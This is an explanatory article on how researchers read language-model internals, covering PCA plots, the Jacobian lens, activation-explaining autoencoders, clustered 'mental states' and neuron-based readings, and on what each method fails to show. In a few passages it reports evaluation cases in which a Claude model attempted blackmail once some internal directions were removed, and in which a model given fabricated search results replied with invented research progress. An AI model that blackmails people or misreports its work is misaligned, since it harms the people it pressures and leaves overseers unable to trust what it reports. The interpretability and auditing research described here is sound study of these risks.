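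Much of the remaining evidence comes from Goodfire, whose *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents the papers on steering, addition and sparse autoencoders as one research program. The three papers share many authors, and their main language experiments all use Llama 3.1 8B. The series' opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable," but it also describes methods based on straight directions as surprisingly powerful. Researchers outside Goodfire have repeated only part of this work. Gupta and colleagues, at Pivotal Research, fitted the weekday ring in the same way and also found a relatively smooth response at layer 28, but they disagree with Goodfire about what lies between the days.

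## Reading the content of a thought from a plot

The weekday circle was easy to label because the researchers knew the right answer to every question and could compare each point with the model's next word. Plots of longer reasoning rarely allow such a check. Someone who sees a path enter a region and concludes that the model is thinking X, for instance that it is in doubt, is making three claims:

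1. The full activation resembles the labeled ones, and not just its projection.
2. The labeled activations have X in common, and not something that happened to accompany X.
3. The model uses this information about X to produce its output.

### Doubt or a long answer?

States with different content can appear at the same point in a plot, as in the earlier example of the hidden yes-or-no direction. The axes also have no names, because PCA uses only the activations and not the texts that produced them. An analyst takes a name such as "doubt" from the prompts or outputs used to color the points, and any other property that varies with the color would fit just as well.

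Suppose a researcher records the activation at the last token of 200 prompts, before the model starts to answer. Half of the prompts are questions the model is unsure about, and it answers each in about 600 tokens. The other half are simple factual questions, which it answers confidently in about 50 tokens. A region on the left of the plot contains 90 of the uncertain prompts and 10 of the simple ones. The name "doubt" for this region fits 180 of the 200 prompts, counting the 90 uncertain ones inside it and the 90 simple ones outside it. The name "long answer" fits the same 180, because every uncertain answer is long and every confident one is short. No analysis of these prompts can therefore show which name is right, even in the full activation space.

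New prompts can break the link. The researcher keeps the axes and the region's boundary fixed and adds prompts of two kinds:

| New prompt | If the region means doubt | If it means a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| "In one sentence, will it rain in Oslo a year from today?" | Inside | Outside |
| "Write out the numbers from 1 to 200 in words." | Outside | Inside |

If 18 of 20 short, uncertain prompts land inside the region and only 2 of 20 long, certain ones do, length is no longer a plausible explanation. The difficulty of the questions could still explain the result, and ruling that out requires testing hard questions that the model answers with confidence. If both kinds of prompt land outside, the region may reflect something else about the original questions, such as their subject.

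*Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes each token by measurements such as the activation's norm, the curvature of the path and the entropy of the next-token prediction. It then clusters the tokens and names regions "exploration," "oscillation" and "collapse." A commenter built a similar map from 24 generated texts and found that regions fitted to some of the texts applied well to the others. But the regions mostly reflected how the path moved and how confident the next-token predictions were. Clusters based only on movement and confidence scored about 0.85 for agreement with the map, on an index where 1 means identical and 0 means chance, while clusters based on the activation vectors alone scored about 0.05.

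### Linking directions to words

Several methods attach content to activations without relying on a plot. They differ in where the words come from.

| Method | Source of the words | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labels on the training examples | Whether the model uses the property |
| J-lens | Average effect on each output token | Whether the word matters in this text |
| Written explanation | A model trained to describe activations | Whether the details are in the activation |
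| Named clusters | A second model's reading of the text | Whether the name fits the computation |
| Neuron outputs | The vector that a neuron adds | What the neurons represent together |

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

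1. Take the activation at one token and one layer, and compute how a small change to it would alter the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones.
2. Average the resulting Jacobians over tokens and over 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$.
3. Multiply it by $W_U$, the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token.

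The averaging is meant to keep an activation's general tendency to lead to a word and remove effects that are specific to one text. To read an activation, the researcher ranks all the tokens by the scores

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the final step scores "spider" by the first and "ant" by the second. If the layers after $\ell$ exchange these two numbers on average, the direction for "spider" at layer $\ell$ is (0, 1, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (1, 0, 0). Without rescaling, the activation (1, 3, 7) then scores 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant." The logit lens, an older method that applies $W_U$ directly, would rank "ant" higher. Swapping the activation's components along the two directions gives (3, 1, 7) and leaves the third number unchanged.

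Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps to test whether the words affect the model's answer. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high just before the answer. After they swapped it for "Rugby," the model answered "Rugby." Another prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained it, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 percent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

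### A small share of the variance

At any one time, only about 25 J-lens directions are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be formed by adding a few J-lens directions with positive weights. In the layers they examined, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

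To test whether this small part is special, they built vectors for concepts without using the J-lens. For one set, they took the average activation after prompts such as "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
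|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A change succeeded in the naming task if the new item reached the model's top five outputs, and in the two-step task if the new answer came first. The researchers rescaled all the changes in the naming task to the same size, so the remainder's failure there was not due to a smaller change.

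Part of the naming result follows from the method, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. The two-step result is more informative in that inserting "ant" produced a different word, "6." The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6," but Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number.

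They also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except the directions for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. On GSM8K problems, the model performed much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

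A small share of the variance can therefore contain much of the information a model can report and reason with. A PCA plot may leave this share out, even with a few more axes. The active directions change with the text, and in the middle layers the full set of directions spans most of the residual stream, so three fixed axes could not show them all.

### Readable, used or merely present

The same experiments show that a property can be readable even when the model doesn't use it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a known language and swapped that language for another in the model's activations, such as "Spanish" for "French." When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on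 in fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been about as readable in this task as in the others.

Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readout. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, although the J-lens showed no numbers. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and the J-lens did show numbers. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

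The J-lens can also miss concepts that take several tokens to express, because each of its directions stands for a single token. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot rule out that the model has content there that the method fails to detect. The readout is also a list of words without grammar, so "dog," "man" and "bite" would not show who bit whom.

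A word's presence also doesn't mean that the model believes or intends anything. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list, its top words included "whale," "ocean" and "submarine." A concept appeared more often when a model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. In a test scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, its top words just before it replied included "leverage," "threatening" and "murder," but it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

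Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the list for that scenario. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This result is much better evidence about the role of "fake" than its appearance in the list, because it links the direction to a change in behavior.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to explain activations in ordinary language. Full sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot, but they can also add plausible details that the activation does not contain. These explanations therefore need similar tests.

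### Naming states with another model

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, used a second language model to name groups of a model's internal states. They recorded activations from a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it solved math problems. They trained a small network to compress the activations of all the tokens so far into 128 numbers, called a macrostate, so that each macrostate was predictable from the one before. They sorted the macrostates into 64 clusters and merged these into 12 groups. GPT-5.4 read typical passages from each cluster and group, then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each.

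The names therefore describe the text the model was processing when its state was in the cluster. Some fit loosely. For example, the model's state was in the cluster named "factor exponent bookkeeping" while it added whole numbers one at a time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the macrostate the model's "mental state," but define this operationally as the coarse phase of computation, such as setting up a problem or checking a result.

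To test the names, they computed a "mental-state interpretability score":

1. One language model reads the full answer and describes how the reasoning proceeds.
2. Another sees only the sequence of named groups, one for every 50 tokens, and writes its own description.
3. A panel of Claude and Gemini models rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10, without seeing the answer.

On 100 held-out problems, the macrostates scored 5.74 on average, compared with 3.52 for a standard sparse autoencoder and 4.86 for a variant designed to find features that persist over time. The macrostates' scores had a standard deviation of 1.59, which gives a standard error of about 0.16, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain their lead.

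The score measures how well the group names recover a story that another model could write from the text alone. It does not compare that story with the model's computation. If the model found the answer early and wrote the remaining steps only as an explanation, the reference description would still present those steps as the reasoning, and the macrostates would earn points for reproducing them. A program that labeled each stretch of text without access to activations might score just as well. A generic story in which the model sets up the problem, calculates, checks and concludes would earn some points on most math problems. Scores for these two baselines would show how much of the 5.74 depends on the activations.

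The format may also favor the macrostates, because a single name for a phase is closer than a list of features to the kind of description the panel was comparing. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that the sparse autoencoders could pass on more information, because they supplied ten features for each stretch of text.

Steering provides better evidence that the cluster names are accurate. GPT-OSS-20B normally added the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu pushed its state toward the cluster named "known formula retrieval," it used the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead. Pushing toward a cluster for resolving ambiguity produced the expected behavior on 30 of 33 new prompts, compared with 20 for a sparse autoencoder. The method could not make the model add the numbers from 1 to 61 one by one, which suggests that it mainly selects among approaches the model might have taken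 anyway.

Groups that are easy to interpret may not capture the property a researcher cares about. In other models, the macrostates only weakly predicted sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's false claim or repeated disagreement. Prediction improved when Ustaomeroglu and Qu added labels for this behavior to the training, but then the researchers were supplying the labels, as they do for an ordinary probe.

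### Reading neurons by their output

Work published in November 2026 meets the same need by starting from the model's own neurons instead of fitted axes or clusters. A neuron in an MLP computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The vector is part of the model's weights, so it does not depend on the analyst's choice of prompts.

Researchers used to name neurons mainly by the texts that activate them, which raises the same problem as naming a region by the color of its points. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead use the J-lens to read what each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when this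 neuron activates did not mention John, although that name is what connects the two cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

A neuron's output is still only a small part of a thought. An output of "John" does not show which John the text is about, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. They read the outputs with the J-lens, so its limits apply here too. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

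Other groups have reached similar conclusions about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, write that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

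Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with a clear meaning could play a different role in combination with others.

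### What a plot is good for

Plots are still useful early on, when a researcher does not yet know what to test. They can expose errors in the data. The commenter on the TinyLlama post found two perfectly clean clusters, one containing the first step of every text and the other the second step. Some measurements of movement do not exist for these steps, and the commenter's program had filled them with zeros. The clusters disappeared once the commenter excluded the two steps.

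A plot can also show large differences between conditions and suggest where to look more closely. Gurnee and colleagues plotted how similarly the J-lens directions were arranged in every pair of layers. The plot had three blocks, with boundaries about a third of the way through the model and shortly before the end. The J-lens itself might have produced these boundaries, so they tested the first one without using the J-lens. They mixed the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___." In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about the boundary onward, it switched abruptly, which is some evidence that the boundary is not just an artifact of the J-lens.

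A hypothesis drawn from a plot can be useful even if it is wrong. The weekday circle suggested that a model might calculate dates by moving around the circle, and experiments testing this idea found a different mechanism.

### Correctness, sincerity and experience

A path can converge, meaning that it stops changing much, even when the answer is wrong, as happened in the looped models that settled on incorrect solutions. The TinyLlama post reaches the same conclusion from interventions that altered the model's path in several ways without reliably improving its answers. It states that "runtime stability does not imply semantic correctness" and that its map is not proof of literal "thinking states."

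Judging sincerity requires comparing what a model writes with what it represents internally. In one of Anthropic's tests, an auditing system gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that the company had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored the results and reported invented research progress instead. While the model read the results, the J-lens showed "fake," "injection" and "fraud," which suggests that it had recognized the results as fake but didn't say so in its reply. A smooth path or tight cluster in a plot contains no such words, and either could appear whether or not the reply was candid. Even a cluster colored "honest" might only contain the prompts that asked for honesty.

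Even the J-lens cannot prove that a model is sincere. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space, and they note that a well-practiced behavior might bypass it, as the line breaks did.

Claims about experience go furthest beyond the evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply," it wrote only the five numbers, while words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" appeared in the J-lens. The prompt had asked for introspection, and "orange" appeared in the same way when the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Both readouts show that the model can keep a requested subject active. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* presents such readouts as thoughts that Claude does not vocalize, but neither readout consists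 of connected sentences, as a monologue would.

Removing the most active J-lens directions also made the model describe itself in more mechanical language, while other changes of the same size had little effect. The same removal flattened its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as those of someone opening an unexpected letter. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about anyone's experience, so the change in the model's self-descriptions doesn't show that the J-space holds the model's own experiences.

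The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has several of the same functions, including report and deliberate reasoning. They also list differences, such as the lack of recurrent loops within a single pass, and "take no position" on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, and their questions partly shaped Gurnee and colleagues' final paper.

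Public accounts often blur the distinction between access and experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by describing brain activity that is "consciously accessible," and Forrest and Caravello's law firm podcast about it is titled *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* The independent explainer *J-Space* is more careful and concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. A PCA plot provides much less evidence, because it does not identify the content of a state or test whether the model can report or use it.
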